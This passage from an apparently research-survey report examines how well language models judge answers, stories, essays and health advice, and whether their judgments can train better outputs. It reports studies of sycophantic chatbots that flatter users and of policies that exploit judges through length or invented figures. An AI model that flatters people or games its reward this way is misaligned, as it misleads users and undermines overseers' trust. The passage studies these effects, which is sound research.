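On trivia, however, there was almost no gap. Models in the Qwen-2 family correctly answered between 7% and 41% of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, but no gap reached one point and some were slightly negative. The other families did no better. Song and colleagues had expected this, because recognising the right answer to a trivia question seems to take the same knowledge as giving it. But they report trivia results only for the "Correct"-probability method, which had been the less reliable one on maths.

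Sudoku should be the opposite case, because a solution is much easier to check than to find. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 small puzzles with a four-by-four grid. Qwen-2's 7-billion-parameter model solved 2% of them and gained nothing from checking its own work. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9%, and using its own checks to select answers raised this to 26%, a far bigger gain than any in maths. Llama 3.1's 70-billion-parameter model also gained, but its predecessor of the same size did not. Song and colleagues suggest that models had seen plenty of marked maths during pre-training but very little marked sudoku, though they say their analysis is mostly after the fact.

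Checking a sudoku is easy in theory, since a short program can do it, but these smaller models couldn't. A model could also fail at the easy parts of judging an essay. Comparing twelve quotations with their sources is simple in principle, but a developer still has to test whether a particular judge does it properly.

These results all come from a single round of selection. When Song and colleagues trained models on their own selected answers and repeated the process, the gap shrank.

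### Judging another model's answers

Song and colleagues also had models judge each other's maths answers. The gap was larger when a stronger judge assessed the same policy, and smaller when the same judge assessed a stronger policy, apparently because the stronger policy's mistakes were harder to detect. A weak judge couldn't always improve on a strong policy. A gap measured before training can therefore shrink simply because the policy improves and its errors become less obvious.

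Lu and colleagues extended this to 37 models and nine sets of problems. Judges produced the largest gains on answers from other model families and the smallest on their own answers. They accepted wrong answers more often when the other model's solutions were more similar to their own. Gains were also larger in maths and logic than on questions that mostly tested knowledge, which fits the trivia result.

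One finding seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' results. Newer models trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while older models gained something. Lu and colleagues suspect that the newer models had already checked their answers while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The gap measures what an additional check adds, so a model that checks its work while writing can have a gap close to zero even if it is a good judge.

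A judge can also beat a majority vote among a model's answers without being good at choosing between them, just because it is better at answering the questions itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which raises this problem in a study of questions about videos, separates the two abilities partly by giving credit only for choices among the candidate answers. Some of the gains remained, including one of 7.94 points over the majority vote when the judge was a different model. If a judge helps only by solving the task, a developer might do better to train the policy on the judge's own answers.

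### Models that answer better than they grade

Other researchers have reported that language models are worse at judging than at producing, which seems to contradict the idea of a positive gap. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on thirteen language tasks, including dialogue, summarisation and commonsense questions. The models first wrote answers, which human raters marked, and then picked the correct answer from a list. On ten of the thirteen tasks, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking the correct one.

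This comparison between models and people is a good reason not to assume that a model that writes fluently can also judge competently, though that assumption would be reasonable for a person. It doesn't show that choosing is harder than writing for a model, because the two scores aren't on the same scale. Raters could accept many different continuations of a conversation, while only one option on the list counted as correct. The experiment also didn't test whether a model's choices would improve its own output.

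*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern in 905 trivia questions. GPT-4 answered 88% of them correctly but graded only 80% of other models' answers correctly. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 79% and 62%. Google's PaLM-2 was better at grading (70%) than at answering (66%). All three often misgraded answers to questions they had answered correctly.

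For those questions, Oh and colleagues report how many right and wrong answers each judge accepted and rejected, which is enough to calculate how much selection would have helped.

| Judge | Answers graded correctly | Right before selection | Right among accepted answers | Gap (points) | Gap divided by room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 74.2% | 91.7% | 17.5 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5% | 83.1% | 86.0% | 2.9 | 0.17 |
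| PaLM-2 | 78.5% | 83.6% | 84.7% | 1.1 | 0.06 |

The three judges graded with almost equal accuracy, but GPT-4 would have been far more useful for selecting answers. It erred mostly by rejecting right answers, which wastes work but doesn't let wrong ones through. PaLM-2, by contrast, accepted 262 of the 313 wrong answers it graded. GPT-4 had a large gap even though it graded less accurately than it answered. The calculation pools different questions, which can inflate a gap, and covers only questions that the judge could answer.

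### Facts a model can confirm but not recall

Davidson and colleagues separated factual gaps from computational and aesthetic ones. To study how factual gaps arise, they invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models from four families on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. During training, they tested whether each model could state the facts, accept correct statements of them and reject false ones.

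All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. For most models the gap closed with more training, although one small model never caught up. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original facts fell sharply, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off. When the researchers replaced an old answer with a new one, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted both as correct. A model with this problem would, as a judge, pass an essay with outdated facts.

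The pattern also appears in much larger models. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When given scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Davidson and colleagues calculate that if Alice and Bob give different scores for a game and Alice is right, GPT 5.4 would accept only Alice's score 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither.

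This result is compatible with the finding that models gain nothing from checking their own trivia answers, mainly because the candidate answers come from different sources. Alice's and Bob's answers come from outside the model, and one of them is guaranteed to be right. A model that checks its own answers may never have produced the right one, in which case checking can't select it. Its own wrong answers may also be harder for it to reject, because whatever made them plausible enough to write can also affect the check. For example, a model that gives the wrong score because it has mixed up two games may accept that score for the same reason, whereas the mix-up gives it no reason to accept a false score that someone else made up.

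This explanation fits both results, but neither study tests it directly. Davidson and colleagues define a version of the gap for a model's own answers and leave best-of-N for later work. The two studies also used different models and asked for verdicts in different ways. When a training judge is a copy of the policy, the trivia result is the closer guide, since the judge will see only what the policy writes. A different model would be judging mistakes it didn't make, as with Bob's, and has a better chance of recognising them.

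### Does skill at a task predict skill at judging it?

If better writers were reliably better judges, developers could skip much of this measurement and use the strongest model they had. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether they are. The study used RLVR to train variants of a single four-billion-parameter model on maths, coding, science, following instructions, using tools, or all five. Each variant then judged its own solutions, seeing only the final answer in outcome judging and all the working in process judging.

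Across the nine variants, task performance had a correlation of 0.63 with skill at outcome judging and −0.53 with skill at process judging. The negative correlation depends heavily on the variant trained on all five subjects together, which scored 58 on process judging while the others scored between 77 and 91. Without it, the scores in the paper's tables give a correlation of roughly −0.35, which is weak evidence from eight data points. *Cliff* (2026) reports the opposite relationship, with better problem-solvers judging the steps of a solution more reliably. However, it compares separate models rather than variants of one model, and a stronger model may simply be better at everything.

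The study of variants also found that seeing the working generally made judging worse when the task was to follow instructions. The working might include a plan for exactly three bullet points, and the judge would credit the plan even if the answer had four. The same could easily happen to a judge that reads a writer's notes along with the essay.

A more recent experiment suggests why strong problem-solvers can be poor judges of reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to maths problems but kept the final answer, for example by deleting an essential step or shuffling the order. Nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. But GPT 5 noticed the damage in only 51.6% of the altered solutions, and the best judge, Claude Fable 5, noticed it in 83.4%. On an easier set of problems, 195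 people solved 80.8% and noticed the damage in 74.5% of the altered solutions.

Sun and colleagues found that the models often approved a solution because its answer matched the one they had worked out themselves. This works well when the answer is what matters. But an essay on free buses has no answer to match, so a judge that is excellent at maths may be relying on a method that doesn't carry over to essays. The solutions were damaged artificially, and people also did little better than chance at noticing the missing steps. Still, a model's maths scores, as solver or judge, aren't a substitute for measuring the gap on essays.

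### Choices that mislead

Some of the true-quality labels have to come from people or from results in the world, at least enough to check any model that supplies the rest. Human readers are slow and expensive, but if a second, stronger model supplies all the labels, the test measures only how far the two models agree. Suppose both score an essay by adding its true quality to its length, and that quality and length vary equally and independently. The two models will agree about every pair of essays, so the first will look like a perfect judge, even though its score has a correlation of only 0.71 with true quality and it prefers the better essay 75% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of eight essays would raise quality by an average of 1.0 standard deviation, and length by just as much.

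Test pairs of very unequal quality also inflate a judge's accuracy. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, GPT-4 picked the correct summary every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. The effect can be large even without trick options. Under the normal model from the graded example, a judge that is correct on about 60% of ordinary pairs would be correct on about 82% if the two essays were always four standard deviations apart. Gaps that large could easily occur if the test compares a strong model's essays with a weak model's. Each test pair should come from one policy answering one prompt, as in training.

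Testing a judge on unusually similar pairs can make it look worse than it is. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the best judge scored the original report above the altered one only 47.5% of the time. The planted faults were deliberately small and a tied score counted as a failure, so this figure doesn't mean the judge did worse than chance. The result is much better evidence of whether judges notice small faults than of how well they would rank eight naturally different reports.

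Finally, a policy can score better after training for reasons largely unrelated to the judge's ability to recognise good work. When Song and colleagues trained two of their models on selected answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap had predicted. The models had learned to state their answers in the format that the marking program expected, so the program stopped missing answers that were already right. In essays, length often causes a similar problem. If readers or the marking scheme favour longer essays, a judge that prefers long ones will appear to have a gap. Measuring the gap on a fixed batch of outputs before any training avoids the formatting problem, and comparing essays of similar length removes much of the effect of length.

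## Judging essays and fiction

A model can learn from its own judgments of fiction only if it can pick out the better of its own drafts. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether small models can do this, trained the models on their own preferences, and asked people whether the stories had improved.

### Picking the best of one's own drafts

Motwani and colleagues claim that a model can pick better stories than it writes on average, that this gap grows with the size of the model and the number of drafts, and that training can use the gap to improve the model's writing.

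An experiment tested the claims that the gap between verification and generation exists and grows. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, wrote N stories for each prompt from a benchmark called FictionBench and compared every pair. The story with the most wins became its pick. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compared the pick with five single drafts for the same prompt. The picks won more than half the time even when N was two, and they won more often as N grew. An eight-billion-parameter version did better than the smaller model at every N.

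GPT-5.2's verdict stands in for true quality here, so the results show only that a small model can pick stories that GPT-5.2 likes.

### Turning the picks into a reward

During training, the judge is a copy of the model as it was at the start. Its weights never change, so it is a frozen judge. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of eight stories, and the judge compares each story with the other seven on a single criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent. With G stories in the group, the reward for story i on criterion m is

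r_m(i) = (number of other stories that i beats on criterion m) / (G − 1)

A story that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. If every comparison has one winner, the rewards average 1/2 however good or bad the group is, so the judge can't give every story the same high mark, as it could if it scored them one at a time.

The judge doesn't use the whole rubric, or list of criteria, from the beginning. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are thirteen. Plot, character and tension come early, and originality comes last. The newest criterion, number k, gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest:

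r(i) = ½ · r_k(i) + ½ · [average of r_1(i), …, r_{k−1}(i)]

When tension is added as the fourth criterion, for example, it gets half the weight, and prompt-following, plot and character get a sixth each. The aim is to change the target before the policy learns to exploit it, since training on one criterion for too long made the stories worse overall. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so with thirteen criteria the judge makes at least 364 comparisons per prompt.

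Motwani and colleagues also work out when such a reward should help. The gain from letting a judge choose between two drafts is

gap = μ · ν

where μ is the average difference in quality between two drafts and ν is the judge's skill. Skill here means how far the judge's chance of picking the better draft exceeds 50%, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two drafts differ by ten points on average and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time regardless of the difference, the gain is one point. A single small training step with a drift penalty of strength β then raises average quality by about gap/(2β). This is a result about one idealised step, and it doesn't guarantee that the gap will stay positive as the policy changes.

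### What the training achieved

Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained Qwen3-4B and one from the original, without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. On individual criteria, their preference for it ranged from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity.

This is the study's only result that doesn't depend on another model's judgment, and it is good evidence for the claim about training. It supports the other two claims only indirectly, because people didn't compare the model's picks with its single drafts. Some of the improvement may also come from telling the model what to aim for, since people wrote the thirteen criteria, which include advice such as "show, don't tell". The study's ablations (tests that remove or change one part of the method) don't include simply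 giving the original model these criteria in its prompt.

In the automatic comparisons, which cover more models, the win rate of a trained model over its own starting point rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. The judge is a copy of the starting point of the model being trained, so larger models also have larger judges. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether larger models benefit more because they judge better or because they write more varied drafts. Training also partly made up for smaller size. The original four-billion-parameter model beat the 14-billion one in only 1.8% of comparisons, and the trained version did so in 27.9%.

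On another benchmark, Creative Writing V3, three models judged stories both by comparing them head-to-head and by scoring them against a rubric. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 69.3% of the time, and the average rubric score it gave rose from 45.4 to 50.1 out of 100. DeepSeek V3.2 also favoured the trained model on both measures. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories 59.2% of the time, but the average rubric score it gave fell from 40.8 to 40.0. The drop is small, and rubric scores may be too coarse to register a modest improvement. Judges may also favour qualities in head-to-head comparisons that earn no points under the rubric.

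The ablations show which part of the method mattered most. The win rates below are against the original Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5.2 as judge.

| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Absolute scores, criteria added one at a time | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Comparisons, all criteria at once | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Comparisons, criteria added one at a time | 73.9% | 69.3% |

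Comparing stories accounts for most of the gain. The evidence that gradually adding criteria makes better stories is much weaker, because a FictionBench run uses only 40 pairs of stories, so a four-point difference could easily be chance. Three random orderings of the criteria scored 73.9% to 81.0% on FictionBench but 51.4% to 72.1% on Creative Writing V3, which also suggests a lot of noise.

Adding criteria gradually helped keep the policy's writing varied. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's word choices are, ended at 93% of its starting value with the full method, but fell to 83% within 300 steps when all the criteria applied from the start. Variety matters because the judge can't choose between drafts that are all alike. Adding a drift penalty, which limits how much the policy can change, cut the FictionBench win rate to 50.5%.

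One of the paper's examples shows what a win can look like. The prompt asks for a chapter about a diplomat who slips away to explore a distant human colony. The original model's colonists differ mostly in height and manner, while the trained model's have skin that has thickened against radiation and wear glowing ink as a sign of rank. But the trained model's dialogue still includes lines like "Understanding is not a bridge. It is a mirror." One character also tells the envoy, whom Earth has sent, that the envoy isn't from Earth.

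### When a judge's feedback made no difference

*Verifier–Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It found that feedback from a fixed judge made a model's outputs slightly worse on average. A third model preferred the outputs produced with feedback 47.97% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

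Qwen3-8B wrote the drafts. A judge read each one, passed or failed it as a whole and wrote a critique. The judge was apparently Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger model that the study uses as its verifier elsewhere. Qwen3-8B then revised the draft once, and the revision replaced the draft only if the draft had failed and the revision passed. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B then compared the result with what Qwen3-8B had written without feedback, and ties counted as half a win.

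The 47.97% is an average over six benchmarks, only two of which are specifically about writing. The figure was 50.54% for stories and 49.50% for WritingBench, a mixed set of writing tasks, so the feedback made almost no difference to writing. The average is low mainly because of a test of instruction-following in long conversations, where the figure was 38.87%. Without that test, the average would be 49.8%.

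The story result also suggests why. Its 95% interval, from 50.20% to 50.93% over 1,024 prompts, is so narrow that nearly all the comparisons must have been ties. Most likely, the judge either passed almost every first draft or failed almost every revision too, so the writer's draft went through unchanged. A judge that gives nearly everything the same verdict would also be useless as a training reward.

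| | *Rubric Curriculum RL* | Fixed judge in Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| Judge | Frozen copy of the writer | Separate, apparently larger model |
| Question to the judge | Which of these two stories is better on this criterion? | Does this response pass? |
| Use of the answer | 1,300 steps of training | One revision |
| Who compared the results | Three people; GPT-5.2 and other models | Qwen3.5-397B |
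| Preference for the new stories | 70.5% (people), 73.9% (GPT-5.2) | 50.54% |

Apart from the form of the question, the biggest difference between revision and training is what the writer has to do. Revision helps only if the writer can act on the criticism. In training, the policy can improve without identifying what was wrong with a story, as long as it sometimes writes a better one and the judge scores that one higher.

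Xu and colleagues got much better results from a single revision by choosing the judge more carefully. They damaged stories by, for example, shuffling sentences or cutting off the ending, then tested whether each judge preferred the undamaged version. They kept the judge whose worst result across the types of damage was highest. With its feedback, preference rose to 62.79% for stories and 56.90% for WritingBench, though these are again one model's preferences. A separate scoring model gave the WritingBench outputs 6.98 out of 10, up from 6.91 without feedback. The fixed judge's low figure is therefore evidence against that judge, but weak evidence about whether model feedback can improve fiction.

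### How often judges agree with readers

The largest test, *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts and readers vote for the stories they like. The stories in each pair share a prompt but received clearly different numbers of votes. The winning story was always posted later, so it didn't win by having more time to collect votes, and it was as likely to be the shorter of the two as the longer. The best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters 73% of the time, and small open models agreed 56–60% of the time. Models that Fein and colleagues trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

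Votes measure popularity with one audience. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke. The stories also came from human amateurs, whose work probably varies more than eight drafts by the same model do.

Judges did much worse on pairs of AI-written texts without obvious faults. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese from 20 models, after removing texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs of very different length. Trained annotators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect, and a pair counted only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text. Fourteen general-purpose models agreed with the annotators 53.9% of the time on average. Under the normal model from the graded example, a judge at that level would gain only about 0.17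 standard deviations by choosing from eight drafts. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% in English, while OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model, scored 48.1%.

The paper's headline figure of 81.8%, for specialised scoring models that write out their reasoning first, comes from one model in one language. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two of its kind scored between 50% and 63%. Results also varied a lot by genre. Thirteen of the fourteen general-purpose models did worse than chance on English scripts. That result seems to rest on only 23 pairs, but it is worrying because a vote among several models wouldn't remove errors that nearly all of them share.

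A four-billion-parameter model can improve its own fiction even though much larger judges do barely better than chance. One likely reason is that Ying and colleagues removed the easy cases from their test. A small model's drafts probably differ in whether they follow the prompt and make sense, and a judge can detect those differences even if it is poor at assessing literary quality. Random mistakes also tend to average out during training, so a judge that is right slightly more than half the time can still help. Nobody has tested how much each explanation matters.

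Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, combined five sets of comparisons, four judged by experts and one by public vote. They also trained an AI judge on about a thousand AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a version edited by a professional writer. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the text that people had judged better. The overall figure also includes a small set of longer stories.

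| Judge | Human text against AI text | AI drafts and professional edits | Award-winning author against a student's imitation | AI texts, public votes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 37.8 | 47.7 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| o3 | 67.7 | 41.4 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Trained on professional edits | 99.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 51.0 | 74.3 |

The overall figures reflect both the ability to judge quality and the ability to spot AI writing. GPT-4o nearly always preferred the AI text to the human one, which accounts for most of its poor overall score, and a commercial AI-text detector scored 65.0% without assessing quality. The results on professional edits are more worrying for training, because GPT-4o and o3 tended to prefer the version that the professionals considered worse. A policy trained on their preferences could bring back the clichés that an editor would cut.

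Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran a test similar to the selection test in the previous section, with people deciding which text was better. A model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and the judge trained on professional edits scored them. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a random edit and the highest-scoring edit. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. This is direct evidence that choosing by a judge's scores can improve writing by professional standards, although this judge had first been trained on professionals' work. The writers preferred the higher-scoring of two texts 66% of the time overall, but only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point and 80% when they were more than three points apart.

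All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models may do better. Newer studies mostly draw on the same human judgments. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests judges on the Reddit pairs and the public votes, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs from Ying and colleagues. A new judge that scores well against these judgments has matched the tastes of the same groups of readers.

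### How often readers agree with each other

Human readers also disagree, which limits how well any judge can match them. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Motwani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams in which experts judging creative writing reached a kappa of about 0.6. If readers choose between two stories and each is equally likely to win, a kappa of 0.6 means that two readers agree 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Motwani and colleagues' own three annotators reached 0.55, and any two of them agreed on 77% to 85% of the pairs.

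A judge can match individual readers slightly more often than they match each other. If two readers each independently pick the generally preferred story in 89% of pairs, they will agree with each other about 80% of the time. A judge that always picks the generally preferred story will agree with each reader 89% of the time. The highest possible score should be higher still on benchmarks that combine several votes and drop close calls, as the Reddit one does. Disagreement between readers therefore can't explain why judges average 53.9% on pairs chosen for their clear verdicts.

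Readers sometimes disagree because they want different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 trained writers and three AI models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in short passages. When the models worked only from prompts, the writers, acting as judges, preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained models on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. A separate group of 131 ordinary readers consistently preferred the AI passages. These readers mostly cared about clarity and flow, while the writers paid more attention to voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

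The table above shows the same split. The judge trained on professional edits did well on experts' choices but scored 51.0% on the public's, below both GPT-4o and o3. Averaging the two groups could produce a reward that suits neither, so a developer has to decide whose taste counts as quality before choosing a judge.

### Essays that make factual claims

Readers don't usually need to look anything up to judge a short story, but fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A language model can read the essay in seconds, but without a search tool or the sources, it can only check the claims against what it remembers and what sounds plausible. A judge that misses an invented statistic will probably prefer a lively essay containing it to an accurate but dull one. Training on such judgments would reward inventing figures whenever they make an essay more persuasive.

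The writing benchmarks can't show how often this happens. Most of them are about style or fiction, and Ying and colleagues excluded texts with factual errors. They also grouped argumentative essays with CVs and meeting minutes and didn't report a separate result for the essays.

Xu and colleagues came closest to measuring this, by testing whether a checker preferred original texts to damaged versions. For answers to general requests, one kind of damage was an added sentence claiming that an outside review had reached the opposite conclusion. The checker preferred the original in at least 17 of 24 pairs for each standard kind of damage, including this one. That is encouraging, but they had picked the checker because it did well on these same pairs, and a sentence that contradicts the rest of the answer is easier to notice than a false figure that supports it.

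Evidence from legal writing suggests that a judge can agree with an expert overall and still assess the substance poorly. In *Vibe Patenting* (2026), a patent attorney and a model judge scored the same AI-written patent drafts. Their scores had an overall correlation of 0.72, with the closest agreement on the quality of the figures. The correlation was only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. Under the same normal model as before, a judge with that correlation would prefer the stronger claims in about 53% of pairs. The model's average score for claims was close to the attorney's, so comparing the averages would not have revealed the problem. Because only one attorney scored the drafts, some of the mismatch may reflect the attorney's own inconsistency.

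A detailed rubric helps with some of this. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that graders of Thai bar exam essays agreed where the rubric was specific and diverged where it gave no guidance. A rubric can list the statutes a good answer should cite, but writing one that covers an argument nobody expected is much harder. Even when graders agree, they may all have believed the same false statement.

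None of these studies directly measures how much a polished style makes up for a false claim, but a developer could do so fairly easily. The developer would start with accurate, plainly written essays and make two polished versions of each, one still accurate and one with an important figure changed. The judge would then compare each polished version with the plain one. If it chose the accurate polished version 80% of the time and the false one 78% of the time, the false figure would barely reduce an essay's chance of being chosen, and training a policy on that judge would do little to discourage false figures.

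## Judging advice

A judge could catch a false figure in an essay by checking the right source, but often no source can show whether advice is good, because that depends on facts the person may not have mentioned, on what happens later and on what would have happened otherwise. The easiest thing to measure is whether the person liked the reply, which a chatbot company can do with a thumbs-up button, but people press the button before they see how the advice turns out.

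How much this matters depends on the kind of advice. Medical professionals have already worked out much of what a good answer in their field contains, and a judge can check a reply against that, but nobody has done the same for advice about a quarrel with a friend.

### Health advice and the physicians' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, turns medical standards into criteria that a model can apply. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey paper, describes it as a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for what a reply should and shouldn't do. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a reply can gain points for a useful suggestion or lose them for a dangerous one. A model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria each reply meets.

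This replaces "Is this good advice?" with smaller questions, but physicians don't always agree on those either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments in which physicians marked a criterion as met or not met. In most cases two physicians marked the same reply against the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all marks were "met", two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is therefore just under 0.4. That is below the figure of about 0.6 that *Rubric Curriculum RL* cites for experts judging creative writing, but the comparison is rough because kappa tends to be low when most marks are the same.

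The model grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas give a range of 55–75% for both. That is lower than the share of cases without a split, probably because it comes from a measure that gives more weight to the rarer "not met" marks. Macro F1, for example, counts success at finding unmet criteria as heavily as success at finding met ones. A grader that marked everything "met" would match about 77% of the physicians' marks but have a macro F1 of 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme of the conversation.

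Choosing different physicians would not have helped much, since differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Missing information mattered more. When a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, physicians split in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the uncertainty was purely medical. Physicians seem to disagree more about how to handle a patient they know too little about than about how to handle a question medicine hasn't settled. Still, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest has no known cause.

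### Training on the criteria

*Rubric Curriculum RL* applied its method for fiction to health advice, again with Qwen3-4B. In this method, a frozen copy of the model compares outputs on a growing list of criteria. The researchers built 13 general criteria from HealthBench's rubrics and added a new one every 50 steps. They trained and tested on the full benchmark, and separately on a "consensus" subset whose criteria several physicians had validated. The table gives the improvement in score over the original model.

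| Training reward | Full set | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores, fixed rubric | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Absolute scores, separate rubric for each conversation | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Absolute scores, criteria added one at a time | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Comparisons, criteria added one at a time | 14.6% | 25.4% |

Switching from absolute scores to comparisons produced most of the gain in fiction, but added between one and two points for health advice. The paper's explanation is that health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can decide whether a reply lists all the side effects of a treatment without seeing any other reply. "Does the story have a clear plot structure?" has no obvious standard for a yes, so the judge learns more by comparing two stories.

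That explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly by, for example, separating the more checkable health criteria from the less checkable ones. The explanation also doesn't account for the largest difference in the table. Adding criteria one at a time more than tripled the gain on the consensus subset but made almost no difference in fiction with absolute scores.

The results are good evidence that a small model can train itself to meet professional criteria, but weaker evidence that its advice improved. The training criteria came from the same rubrics as the test, and the study reports no opinions from physicians or patients on the new replies. An average score can also hide the replies that matter most. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that HealthBench scores fall by a third in the worst case, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and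 asking for missing context.

Financial advice has a partial standard of this kind. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane that compared AI advice with the saving, spending and investing patterns that standard economic models recommend. Following the advice would move people closer to those patterns, although the AI was poor at adjusting spending when income changed. A judge could use the same comparison as a reward, but the reward would be only as good as the economic model and its assumptions about what the person wants.

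### What people reward when they rate advice

For personal advice, the obvious substitute for a professional standard is the recipient's own rating, but people tend to rate a model higher when it takes their side. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's flattery or unwarranted agreement.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that supported them or sided with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that approved or disapproved of what they had done. Participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. Those replies also made them surer that they were right, and reduced their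 willingness to apologise or make amends by 10% in the live conversations and by 21–28% in the imagined disputes.

In the imagined disputes, the Reddit verdict is some independent evidence that the approving reply was worse. In the real disputes, nobody knew who was right, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of disapproval.

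Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) also tested a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation didn't make participants blame the other person more, or see that person's point of view less, than a neutral conversation did. Some of the harm that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from comparing the flattering chatbot with a disapproving one, although the two teams measured different things. The finding that people prefer flattery has held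 up better than the finding that one flattering conversation does harm.

The effects may differ with longer use. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people assigned to a flattering chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people assigned to a neutral one did. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives away from the chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

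A developer could ask a narrower question than "Was this a good reply?" In one of the same team's experiments, flattery raised people's ratings of emotional support but made no significant difference to their ratings of practical advice and new perspectives. Asking about practical help might therefore remove much of flattery's advantage, though it wouldn't necessarily reveal which reply contained better advice. Asking whether the reply was objective looks less promising, because participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described chatbots that merely echoed their views as "objective" or "fair".

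More flattery doesn't always earn more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 398 people use it either to discuss policy or to get feedback on their own emails. A version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9% on a standard test of accuracy when users push back, against 59.6% for the ordinary model. People found that version less respectful and less satisfying, but they rated two deliberately flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. Neither task was personal advice, and with about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed small differences. Still, it suggests that a reward based on approval would penalise disagreement even if it gave no bonus for extra praise.

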